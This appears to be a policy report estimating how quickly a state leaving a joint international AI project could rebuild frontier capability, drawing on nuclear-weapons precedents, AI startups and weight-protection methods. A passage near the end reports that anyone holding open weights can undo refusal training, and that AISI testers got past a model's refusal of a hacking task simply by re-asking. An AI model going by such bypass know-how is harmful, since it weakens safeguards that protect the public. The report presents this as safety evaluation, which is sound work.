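In a joint project with data centers on members' home soil, destruction would be harder than in Plan A, because the host's army would be guarding the site and the other members would have to attack an ally. The closest nonviolent alternative would be for a foreign crew to disable the machines before leaving, provided the host's police didn't stop them first. Destroying the chips would cause the longest delay of any of these measures, since a state under embargo could hardly replace them. But if nobody is likely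 to use the right to destroy a site, it adds little delay and makes the host a target in other countries' conflicts.

Caps and locks suit a joint project better, and their delays add up. A host with as many chips as the first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 114 days. With the number of chips capped at 79,000, the run would take a year. If a lock also kept the chips idle for six months after the exit, which is a guess, the host would need about 18 months.

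Of these measures, a loyal host has the least reason to fear a cap, because a cap gives nobody the power to switch the host off. Locks do give others that power, so the signing rule matters a great deal. Letting any single member halt the machines adds no delay over a two-thirds rule as long as four of the other members would refuse to sign for a defector anyway. It would, however, allow the least reliable government in the project to shut down any host.

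These measures would do little to constrain the US. Under Forethought's design, the US would host half of the project's compute, so no useful cap could apply to it. The other founders would depend on locks that the US government had agreed to, fitted to chips designed mostly by American companies.

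## Trained people and knowledge that cannot be written down

Caps and locks apply only to hardware. A departing state can also recall the people it sent to the joint project, and its former partners cannot remove what those people have learned. This knowledge saves the state more time when less of the work can be learned from documents.

### What documents leave out

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reprints a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design that he wrote with Graham Spinardi. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a file, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how, and children learn by trying, with someone to show them. Skills like this can die out if nobody practices them, and a newcomer without a teacher has to rediscover them.

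Some of the best physicists of the 1940s badly underestimated how much of this kind of knowledge a bomb would take. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. It grew partly because an unexpected finding about plutonium ruled out the simplest design. But much of the work was practical, such as casting explosives without bubbles and firing all the detonators at the same instant.

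MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer models with up to a million lines of code, but they still relied on experience to decide which parts of a model to trust. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful. One man had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. The interviewees had a motive to stress experience, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, but colleagues who favored a ban didn't deny that experience mattered.

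AI researchers need similar judgment. They have to decide whether a method that helped a small model will help one a thousand times larger, or whether a sudden rise in errors during a training run will pass. They can probably relearn such skills faster than bomb designers could, because they can train a small model in hours, whereas test explosions were scarce and expensive. But the largest training runs are also scarce and expensive, and only people who have worked on one have seen what goes wrong at that size.

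The early years of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, show what happens when a team has the documents but little experience. Livermore opened in September 1952. Its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's files, and it could draw on the national stock of bomb material, but few of its staff had designed a weapon, and bad relations between the laboratories made it hard to get help in person. Its first two bombs fizzled in spring 1953, and the first left its test tower standing. A third test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore first succeeded in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Part of the delay came from its choice to use an untried uranium compound instead of copying a design that worked.

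### Britain after 1946

Britain is the closest precedent for a state leaving a joint project, although American law forced it out. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts 19 members of the wartime British mission there, who worked in most of the laboratory's divisions. James Tuck helped develop the explosive lenses, which focus a blast inward to crush the plutonium core. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluid flow, gave the Americans much of their understanding of the physics of that process. Other British scientists worked on uranium enrichment in California and on reactor design in Montreal.

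The Americans kept the British out of plutonium chemistry and metallurgy at Los Alamos. They also told the Montreal team nothing about plutonium or the large reactors that produced it.

Congress ended technical cooperation in August 1946, and British scientists still in the US lost access to papers they had written days before. Ministers in London decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and the returning scientists wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating all the work. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they often didn't know how to make the parts. None of them, for example, could make a crucible that would not dissolve in or react with molten plutonium.

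Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. The first American bomb had taken about three years.

Most of that time went on producing plutonium, which took nearly five years from the start of construction to having the core. Work on the reactors at Windscale began in September 1947, and the first one started up in October 1950. The separation plant received its first radioactive fuel in February 1952. The first plutonium metal, cast that March, was too impure for a bomb, and the designers needed enough pure metal for a core by August.

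The designers still had work to do while they waited for the plutonium. They changed the core's design in 1950 because they feared it might go critical during assembly in flight, and changed it again in 1951. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their molds, so the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. Trials did not show that the flaws were acceptably small until the summer of 1952. If the plutonium had arrived two years earlier, the design would probably not have been ready.

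Britain also underestimated the staff it needed. A 1944 plan for a postwar research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, was based on a staff of fewer than 400. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. William Penney, who ran the bomb design, first asked for 220 people and by mid-1948 needed nearly 500. Other departments resisted giving up skilled staff.

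The Soviet program is evidence that experienced people are not decisive. The Soviets had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, but nobody in their program had worked on it. They still tested a copy after four years, faster than Britain with its returning scientists, though Stalin gave the work enormous priority and Britain was nearly bankrupt. The Soviets did have to repeat most of the calculations and experiments, and their chief designer, who had asked for 70 people, needed many times that number. Both programs fit Dennis's conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a program but causes more early failures and raises the cost.

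A state that seized a working data center would be like Britain if Windscale had already been running. It would skip the slowest step but still have to build up a staff that could use the data center. Britain's 69 months are therefore much too long as an estimate for AI, and nobody can say exactly how much of that time was due to gaps in skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to estimate a number of months from such histories.

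Britain did worse when measured by its lag behind the frontier. It tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the US did, and a month later the US tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957, which cut the lag to about five years. It worked alone until the US began sharing again in 1958. In that time it reached the level the US had been at when they parted, but it remained years behind the frontier throughout.

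### China after 1960

The Soviet Union had been training China's staff but had shown them little about weapons when it ended its help. In June 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew a promise to supply a model bomb. Shen and Xia report in *Between aid and restriction* that Moscow had recalled every specialist working on the Chinese weapons program by August 1960. China tested a bomb a little over four years later, on 16 October 1964.

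The Soviets had supplied China with a reactor, designs for a uranium-enrichment plant, and general training for thousands of nuclear engineers. They shared far less about weapons. Chinese colleagues remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Two of the designers left behind shredded papers that were still legible and proved useful.

As in Britain, producing the fissile material took most of the time. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced enough uranium by January 1964, 41 months after the last specialists were recalled and only nine months before the test. Meanwhile, the designers struggled with much the same problems as other weapons programs, including explosive lenses and bubbles in the uranium castings.

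Soviet officials claimed that their help had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects the claim and argues that the aid was limited and, in the longer term, a hindrance. The Soviet estimate looks far too high. It implies that the Chinese program, which took nearly ten years, would have taken about 25 without help, whereas the Soviet, British and French programs each took between four and six. But Shen and Xia think the aid laid the foundation of China's nuclear industry. Khrushchev's government withheld knowledge of the bomb itself but helped with the slowest step, and the Lanzhou plant probably could not have been ready by 1964 without Soviet designs.

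### Companies founded by people who left

The AI industry has more recent cases. Researchers who leave a leading company generally can't take its code or models, so their first year or two gives some idea of how far experience alone can take them. The best-known example is Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, formerly vice president of research at OpenAI, founded in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several OpenAI colleagues (Staley, *What is Anthropic?*). The table compares it with two other new companies, Meta's rebuilt laboratory, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did not start with people from a leading Western laboratory. "Near the frontier" means the first release that came close to the best public models of its day on common tests, which is a matter of judgment.

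| | Founded | Early staff | Compute | Months to first model | Months to near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | About a dozen from OpenAI | Rented | About 11, unreleased | About 38 (Claude 3) |
| xAI | March 2023 | 12 founders, several from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI | Rented, then its own site | 8 | 17 (Grok-2) |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Three founders from DeepMind and Meta; about 20 staff by the end of the year | Rented, plus a public supercomputer | 5 | 10 (Mistral Large) |
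| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities | About 10,000 Nvidia A100s bought by its parent | 4 | 17 (V3) |
| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 | Recruits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, plus existing staff | Meta's own, among the largest anywhere | 9 | 9 (Muse Spark) |

Anthropic was faster than its 38 months suggests. It had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. The time from its founding to that chatbot was about 18 months, close to the figures for xAI and DeepSeek.

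Meta provides the best evidence that people can be the bottleneck. Abecassis and colleagues observed in November 2025 that Meta had plenty of computing power and data but seemed to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Meta had hired some researchers from its rivals that summer, reportedly offering a few of them more than $100 million each. Nine months after opening a new laboratory, it released a model close to the best. The company also reorganized and spent more on data centers, so the new staff were not the only reason for the improvement.

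DeepSeek is the best evidence that experience at a leading laboratory isn't essential. It matched xAI's 17 months with a young staff who had mostly trained in China. But its parent, a hedge fund, had already spent years building computing clusters for trading and had engineers who knew how to run them. DeepSeek could also study what its rivals had published. Experience at a leading laboratory is evidently useful, but a company can do without it if it has good engineers, enough chips and time to practice.

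The median of 17 months comes from five companies that all succeeded, and the table leaves out those that didn't. Adept, which former Google and OpenAI researchers founded in 2022, never produced a frontier model, and Amazon hired much of its team in 2024. Germany's Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the largest models the same year. Inflection, led by a co-founder of DeepMind, did get a model close to OpenAI's best in March 2024, but most of its staff left for Microsoft that month. A departing state can't assume it would succeed, although it could keep paying for a program that private investors would have abandoned.

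These companies also had advantages that a departing state would lack. They could rent or buy more chips as they grew. DeepSeek's parent had bought its A100s before the US restricted such sales. The Western companies could hire people with rare skills from anywhere. A state under embargo would have to rely on the chips on its soil and whoever was willing to work there. But its staff might have been working together on the newest model a week earlier, and they would know the project's methods as well as any founder knew a former employer's.

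A state that leaves the project might follow the same course as Mistral, which got near the frontier in ten months with a couple of dozen people and then fell behind as American companies spent far more on compute.

### Whether staff would go home

Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the US and China. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized states could "call home" a large share of them if they offered good salaries and an inspiring project.

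That figure counts people who might have a reason to move, not people who would move. It also covers all but two countries, so the number with ties to any single departing state is probably small. Highly cited researchers also tend to be senior, and a departing state would need the less famous engineers who keep a training run going.

Britain got its scientists back partly because the war was over and American law had shut them out. Even so, Penney meant to return to university life until the civil service recruited him, and Tuck moved back to the US in 1949. China also attracted some scientists back from abroad. The Nuclear Museum credits Mao Zedong with pushing for their return and cites Qian Sanqiang, who came back from Paris and founded China's atomic energy institute. But Qian returned in 1948, before Mao's government existed.

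AI researchers have shown more loyalty to colleagues than to institutions. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Money also matters, though at least two of Meta's highly paid recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. The remaining members of a joint project could use both motives by offering the departing state's citizens residence, their existing salaries and the chance to stay with their teams. That state could pressure its citizens through their passports or families, but it would struggle to make reluctant researchers inventive.

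The answer also depends on where people already live. If Britain left, a British engineer in California would have to choose between keeping the job and moving home, whereas most of Google DeepMind's London staff could stay where they were. If the joint project had hired a company like DeepMind, Britain would already have a complete research team in the country, including its foreign members, and might only need to persuade them to stay. Planners would overlook this if they considered where to put the project's chips but not where its laboratories are.

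Headcount alone is unlikely to hold back a state that leaves. If it had 200 people in the project and half came home, it would have several times Mistral's early staff. It would be in more trouble if everyone who understood one essential part of the work stayed behind.

### AI agents in place of engineers

A state that lacks skilled people can try to buy machines with the skill built in. MacKenzie and Spinardi call these "black boxes" and use Iraq to test how much they help. Between the mid-1970s and 1991, Iraq bought computers, vacuum furnaces, cameras for studying implosions and a press for making explosive lenses. It produced at least five bomb designs, each better than the last, but never a finished design. An Israeli air raid in 1981 destroyed its intended source of plutonium. A shortage of skilled staff also slowed its uranium enrichment and bomb design.

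AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor, could be far better substitutes because they can adapt to problems that nobody anticipated. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which translates human-readable code into machine instructions. The resulting compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, cost roughly $20,000 and could compile the Linux operating system. But Carlini designed the tests and set up how the agents worked. The agents could also check their results against an existing compiler, and they would have no equivalent reference when training a new frontier model.

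That month Anthropic also asked 16 of its staff whether the same model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so. Models improved quickly afterwards, but the AI Futures Project's August forecasts still placed the Automated Coder in 2027 or later. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that agents can take over much of the programming while people still decide what to try and which results to believe.

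A defector would benefit from this only if it had good agents. Its former partners would presumably cut off access to theirs, leaving it with any model it had copied or with weaker, openly published ones. Running them would take little compute. If each copy needs about 25 H100s, 100 copies would occupy 2,500 chips, or 1% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. Each copy can also work on many tasks at once.

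Agents would probably help most with the engineering that a small team has no time for, such as rewriting software for different chips or restarting a run after a fault. A state with ten people who had trained a frontier model might manage with far fewer junior engineers. A state without such people would have nobody to tell it when the agents were wrong. Experience should matter less as the agents improve. If the joint project trains its agents on its own experiment records, some of its staff's experience will end up in the agents' weights, where anyone with a copy can use it.

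### Dividing the work, and what that costs

The members could organize the project so that no state's citizens know enough to repeat it alone. Urenco's partners do something similar by dividing expertise in enrichment. A joint AI project might assign the training data, the chip software, the main training run and the later training to separate teams, and let each team see only what it needs from the others.

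The British case shows that such barriers cause delay. Plutonium metallurgy, which the Americans kept to themselves, was one of the weakest areas of the British program. But the barriers were not permanent. The Montreal scientists devised their own process for separating plutonium from spent fuel. The process also recovered the uranium, which the American one wasted, and the plant that used the Montreal process exceeded its production targets for twelve years.

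Barriers also harm the project that sets them up. American officials first wanted the British at Los Alamos to work as a separate group but soon dropped the idea. *Woolwich, Bruceton, Los Alamos* describes how the laboratory's leaders deliberately brought researchers together to share ideas, which contributed to the design of the explosive lenses. Taylor could hardly have corrected the Americans' thinking about implosion if they had not been allowed to tell him about it. An earlier break in cooperation, in 1942 and 1943, had already harmed the American project. By the time British experts could see the plans for an American enrichment plant, the engineers had too little time to adopt any of the major British proposals.

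A joint AI project would have the same difficulty. A training run can go wrong because of bad data, a software bug, a faulty chip or some combination of them, and the quickest way to find the cause is to put people who know about each in the same room.

Mixing nationalities within every team disrupts the work less, since people can still talk freely, but it works well only if the teams are small. Suppose the project needs 12 specialties and a state supplies 15% of the staff, spread at random. If each specialty has n people, the chance that the state has nobody in a given one is 0.85^n. With five people in each, the state would have nobody in about five of the 12 on average. With 20 in each, that average falls below one, so a large project would have to reserve some specialties for citizens of other states. That would be hard on the state's researchers, who might lose jobs they were best qualified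 for because of their citizenship.

Rotating staff between teams is risky because it gives them the overall view that divided teams are meant to prevent. Sending them home after a fixed term spreads the knowledge further. A state with 50 posts and two-year terms, for example, would have trained 250 people after ten years. Shorter terms would limit what each person learned, but people would leave just as they became useful to the project.

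Limiting the number of people who see the whole project may be a better tradeoff. Fuchs knew so much about the Los Alamos bomb that he became the Soviets' main source and one of Britain's most valuable witnesses. A project could restrict the full record of its experiments to a small group drawn from several states and let everyone else work normally within their own area. But the group would become a bottleneck, because other staff would have to bring it any problem that crossed team boundaries.

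All these arrangements have another drawback if the members measure breakout time by how far the defector lags behind the project. Suppose divided teams add six months to a defector's work but slow the project's research by 10%. Over two years the project loses about two and a half months of progress, so the defector has that much less to catch up on and the net delay is about three and a half months. The members would lose that progress even if nobody left.

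## Methods and model weights

A departing state's staff would take their tacit knowledge with them, and the state could also copy much of what the joint project produced onto a disk. This includes the ideas behind the project's models, the code, settings, tasks and data used to train them, and the finished weights. Copying doesn't remove the original, so the other members may never find out what the departing state has.

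### What each kind of copy saves

Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a conversation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published little about the method, but rivals could see that it worked. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model of similar strength, 130 days later (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). DeepSeek may already have been working on the problem, and OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

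Staff from a joint project would know roughly how its methods work and which alternatives had failed, so a new program could avoid repeating the failures. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper that argues for tighter limits on China's access to chips and models, points out that finding better methods itself takes a lot of compute.

Methods lose value as other people find better ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. A state that left and discovered nothing itself would need three times as much compute as its former partners to get the same result after one year, and nine times as much after two. It could still rebuild the project's old model with the same amount of compute as on the day it left.

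Code and training recipes save engineering time and help a team avoid failed runs. A recipe here means the settings for a training run, such as the mixture of data, the order in which the model sees it and how strongly each batch adjusts the weights. A team that remembers the methods but has lost the code could rewrite it, probably within months, and AI agents would shorten the job. Code becomes outdated mainly when the hardware changes, so it stays useful for as long as the state runs the chips it seized.

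Training tasks are harder to memorize. A large collection may contain many thousands of problems, each with a program that checks the answer, and experts have to write or review much of it. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. That suggests the pipelines are expensive.

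These task collections become less useful as models improve. The training algorithm compares a model's attempts at a task and reinforces the successful ones, so the model learns nothing from a task where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the variance in outcomes is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. A collection that was very useful for training one generation of models may therefore be of little use for the next, but it would be close to ideal for a state trying to rebuild the older generation.

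Having the model weights saves a departing state the most work, because it doesn't have to repeat the training run. But weights also become outdated fastest if the state wants to keep up with the frontier.

### Khan and the Urenco centrifuge

Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, lost centrifuge designs to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who was not supposed to see them. Khan began work in May 1972 at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance but with his employers' consent, according to Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had them to himself for 16 days.

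The US already feared in the 1960s that a foreigner might get hold of centrifuge designs, and partly for that reason it pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify the technology, according to *Part 1* (2021), a history of the affair.

Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

| Event | Date | Time since Khan left |
|---|---|---|
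| Khan leaves the Netherlands | 15 December 1975 | – |
| He founds his own laboratory | 31 July 1976 | 7½ months |
| First enrichment | April 1978 | Nearly 28 months |
| 90% enrichment | Early 1983 | Just over 7 years |
| Weapon ready to test | December 1984 | Just under 9 years |

The last two dates come from Khan himself, in a 2009 television interview that Aftergood (2009) summarized in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program*. Khan had reason to boast, but his dates are loosely consistent with Laufer's chronology, in which Pakistan first had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s. The breakout time could also be counted from August 1975, when Pakistan began buying parts from Urenco's suppliers, four months before Khan left.

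The blueprints helped most in the first 28 months. Pakistan then needed nearly five years to get from a first trace of enriched uranium to weapons-grade material, which required a full plant with many machines running together. A participant recalled in Arab News' *The road to Pakistan’s uranium enrichment* that the team started every stage at once, ordering equipment and planning the main plant while still making prototypes. That risk is sensible only for people who already trust the design. A state with a proven training recipe could take a similar risk by committing its chips to a large run without first testing the method at several smaller sizes.

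The dates show how fast a program with copied designs moved, but not how much time the copying saved. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that withholding the technology can do much to stop a determined state. Kemp argues from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If Kemp is right, Pakistan might have succeeded without the copied designs, though perhaps later.

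The stolen centrifuge design stayed useful for decades. Pakistan's first working centrifuge, the P-1, was adapted from the G-1. Khan's network later sold P-1 parts to Iran, and Iran's IR-1, the centrifuge used in the 2015 breakout calculations, is a version of the P-1. Urenco had much better centrifuges by then, but the old ones could still enrich uranium to 90%. Copied AI methods would stay useful this long only to a state that wanted one fixed capability and did not care how far ahead the others were.

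Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, so this was espionage rather than defection. A departing member would probably do better, because many more of its staff would have worked on the designs legitimately, and they could have spent years preparing copies.

### Black boxes

The centrifuge industry later began supplying centrifuges as "black boxes", which would have made Khan's job harder. The manufacturer's own people assemble and install the sealed machines, and the customer runs the plant and sells the enriched uranium without learning how the machines work inside. Urenco and the French company Orano jointly own the main Western supplier, Enrichment Technology Company. It supplied a plant in New Mexico, described in *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*, and Orano's plant in southern France.

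A black box prevents the customer from copying a machine but not from misusing it. Orano's plant can do about 7.5 million SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. If engineers rearranged the cascades, that would be enough for 1,500 bombs a year, at 5,000 SWU per bomb. Both host countries already had nuclear weapons, so the practice has not been tested with a host that wanted to break out.

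The nearest equivalent in AI is remote access. Members could send requests to the joint model and receive answers while the weights stayed in a few guarded data centers. A member that left would lose access and have no copy of the model to run.

A rival that collects enough of a model's answers can distill the model by training its own on them, whereas enriched uranium contains few clues to the design of the centrifuge that made it. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, but OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. A member of a joint project wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, and might have been saving the answers to its own requests for years. To limit this, the project would have to cap each member's use or watch for suspicious patterns, and honest members would dislike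 both.

### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project has estimated leakage under three regimes as part of its work on Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese slowdown. Under full openness, companies publish nearly all their code, methods and experiments but keep the weights and some of the data inside guarded data centers. Under filtered openness, researchers work inside a secured site, and auditors release edited reports about what happens there. Under strict secrecy, researchers and auditors live on the site and cannot leave or communicate with anyone outside.

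| | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered openness | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The last column is a simple average of the other two, because the calculation assumes that half of AI progress comes from better methods and data and half from more training compute. Outsiders can benefit from that compute only by getting the weights. All these figures are judgements. The group calls its estimates for methods very rough and says its members aren't security experts.

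The total also depends on assuming an even split. Under full openness, about 53% would leak if three quarters of progress came from methods and data, and about 24% if only a quarter did. Anthropic attributes most past gains to compute, which would favor the lower figure.

The estimates describe what a secret program outside the joint project would obtain, but a member state starts inside it. Under filtered openness, the group expects methods to leak mainly through the memories of researchers who come and go. A member that left would bring home everyone it had sent, with whatever they remembered. Strict secrecy could hold leakage near 7% only if the project kept the departing state's citizens on the site after their government had left, which no democratic government is likely to accept for its own people.

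It is easier to cap outgoing data than to keep people from talking. The AI Futures Project's version of full openness would limit all data leaving the research data centers to a total of about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief would need 23 days to transfer a two-terabyte model, even with the entire connection. The cap works against hackers and dishonest employees, but not against a government that seizes the building and carries out the disks.

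The group still recommends full openness, because it thinks badly informed regulation is more dangerous than secret programs. To reduce how much can leak, it would steer companies toward getting most of their progress from larger training runs rather than new methods. A joint project that followed this advice would leave a defector with fewer secrets, but it would need more data centers, some of them on the defector's territory.

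### The open-weight floor

A state that took nothing from the project could still download a good open-weight model. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone with enough chips can run, study and modify them. Every state that leaves can therefore start with at least the capabilities of the available open-weight models.

On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka found that a proprietary model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier measurements are similar, with Epoch AI putting the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026.

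The lag is longer on some specialized tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts it at four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October the lag was six to seven months on a different set of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro across several fields in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

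Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because anyone training a model can see the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. A cautious planner would therefore assume that a state that leaves with nothing starts three to ten months behind the best released models. The joint project may also have stronger unreleased models, which would add to the gap.

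The floor set by open-weight models matters most when breakout means reaching a specific dangerous capability. If an open-weight model already has that capability, every state with a few dozen suitable chips has it too, and leaving the project adds nothing. The developer's safeguards offer little protection. AISI explains that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

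The floor may not stay so close to the frontier. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private, though Moonshot has since published several strong ones. Under Forethought's design, members would ban frontier training outside the project, so their companies would have no new frontier models to publish. The project's training runs would also be several times larger than anyone else's. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, cutting off their access to the best models would slow them further. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that the best closed models made in spring 2026. In a joint test that July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 performed well below the newest of those closed models.

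### What a retained copy adds

A state that keeps a copy of the joint model's weights starts level with the project's best model instead of three to ten months behind. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, this advantage lasts six months after the exit, when anyone can download an equally good model. It lasts longer if open-weight developers stop publishing weights or fall further behind.

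While the advantage lasts, the copy can help the state's researchers with programming and experiments. The state can also use it to train new models. A company that distills a rival's model over the internet sees only the text of the answers, and the rival can close the company's accounts. The holder of the weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow and see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. A new model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen text alone. A state without the project's tasks and data could replace some of them this way.

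None of this produces a successor by itself. A new model that only imitates the copy will usually be about as good or slightly worse. To build a better model, the state needs tasks that the copy can't yet solve reliably, methods for learning from them and enough chips for training.

### Dividing the weights

Forethought proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founders "if technically feasible", with two thirds of them needed to unlock the model.

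Storing weights this way is feasible. The project would encrypt the model with a secret key, which is a very large number, and divide the key instead of the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose any two of three members should be able to recover the key, and the key is 7. The project picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The three members receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One member alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

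Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require six of nine founders, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Every member country could then store a copy of the encrypted file, and no founder could open it alone.

Running the model exposes its weights to the host. Ordinary chips can compute only with readable weights, so once six founders have supplied their shares, the data center running the model holds a full copy in memory. The host could copy it to a disk in well under a day. Training carries a greater risk because the weights change after every batch, and the training site always holds the latest version.

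Engineers have three partial remedies. The most practical is to give the decryption key only to the chips. Recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, can receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and let a distant party verify which software they are running. The founders would release the key only to chips that passed this check, so technicians would never handle readable weights. The protection is weaker against a government that can take the machines apart. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from server processors with similar protections, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

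Several parties can also use cryptography to run a model jointly while each holds only a scrambled share of the weights. This would keep the model divided even in use, but the parties have to exchange messages at almost every step, which slows the computation. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of seven billion weights. Later systems are faster, but a model with a trillion weights is more than a hundred times larger than that one, so the method is probably still impractical for frontier models.

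A cruder method is to place different layers of the network in different countries. Each word-piece has to pass through every site in turn. A circuit of the nine founders' capitals is about 42,000 km, which light in a fiber-optic cable covers in about a fifth of a second. An answer of 1,000 word-pieces would take at least three and a half minutes, and an agent that wrote 100,000 would need nearly six hours. The sites could work on many requests at once, so total output might not fall much. However, any founder could stop the model by switching off the layers it hosts, and a host with most of the layers could probably retrain the missing ones for much less than the cost of a new model. Shares of a key, by contrast, are useless until someone has enough of them.

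Dividing the weights would restrain the US least, because the US government could seize machines in American data centers while they were running a model. It would restrain a smaller founder much more, provided the project ran no copies on that founder's territory. That founder would leave with one share of a key and would have to start from the best open-weight model it could download.

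## Estimating the interval: a model and three worked cases

Estimating breakout time takes two calculations. The first is a schedule, which gives the month in which the departing state could finish a first model of its own. The second compares the state's research speed with the project's to estimate how far behind the state would be and whether the gap is growing.

### A schedule for the first model

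Suppose a state seizes a site with 253,000 H100 equivalents, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. The state wants to rebuild the project's latest model, which took 10^27 FLOP to train. The main run would take 114 days. The other durations in the table are invented.

| Step | Months | Has to wait for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the site running | 3 | Nothing | Month 3 |
| Assemble a team | 4 | Nothing | Month 4 |
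| Collect data and training tasks | 5 | Nothing | Month 5 |
| Experiments | 4 | Site and team | Month 8 |
| Main training run | 4 | Experiments and data | Month 12 |
| Later training and testing | 2 | Main run | Month 14 |

The first three steps run in parallel and the rest in sequence, so the finish date depends on the slowest chain, which here starts with recruiting. Getting the site running in one month instead of three would not bring that date forward, because the state would still be waiting for its team. The data could arrive three months late without delaying the finish.

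Delays therefore don't always add together. A remote lock that kept the chips idle until month 6 would postpone the model by only two months, since the state would have spent the first four recruiting anyway. Similarly, a state that had secretly prepared its team and data before it left would save only one month, because it would then have to wait for the site. If it had also done the experiments beforehand, under cover of its ordinary project work, it would save five months in total.

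The four months for experiments may be too short. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that synthetic data and unreleased models also use computing before the final run. The schedule gives experiments only about as many chip-days as the main run. That might be enough for a state whose staff remember which ideas failed.

Fourteen months falls within the 10 to 17 months that Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek took to get near the frontier, which is some reassurance about the invented figures. But a failed main run would add up to four months, and the finished model would only match one that the project had 14 months earlier. Whether the state could ever get closer than that depends on the speeds of both programs.

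### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan divides the speed of a trailing program into two parts:

speed = a + δG

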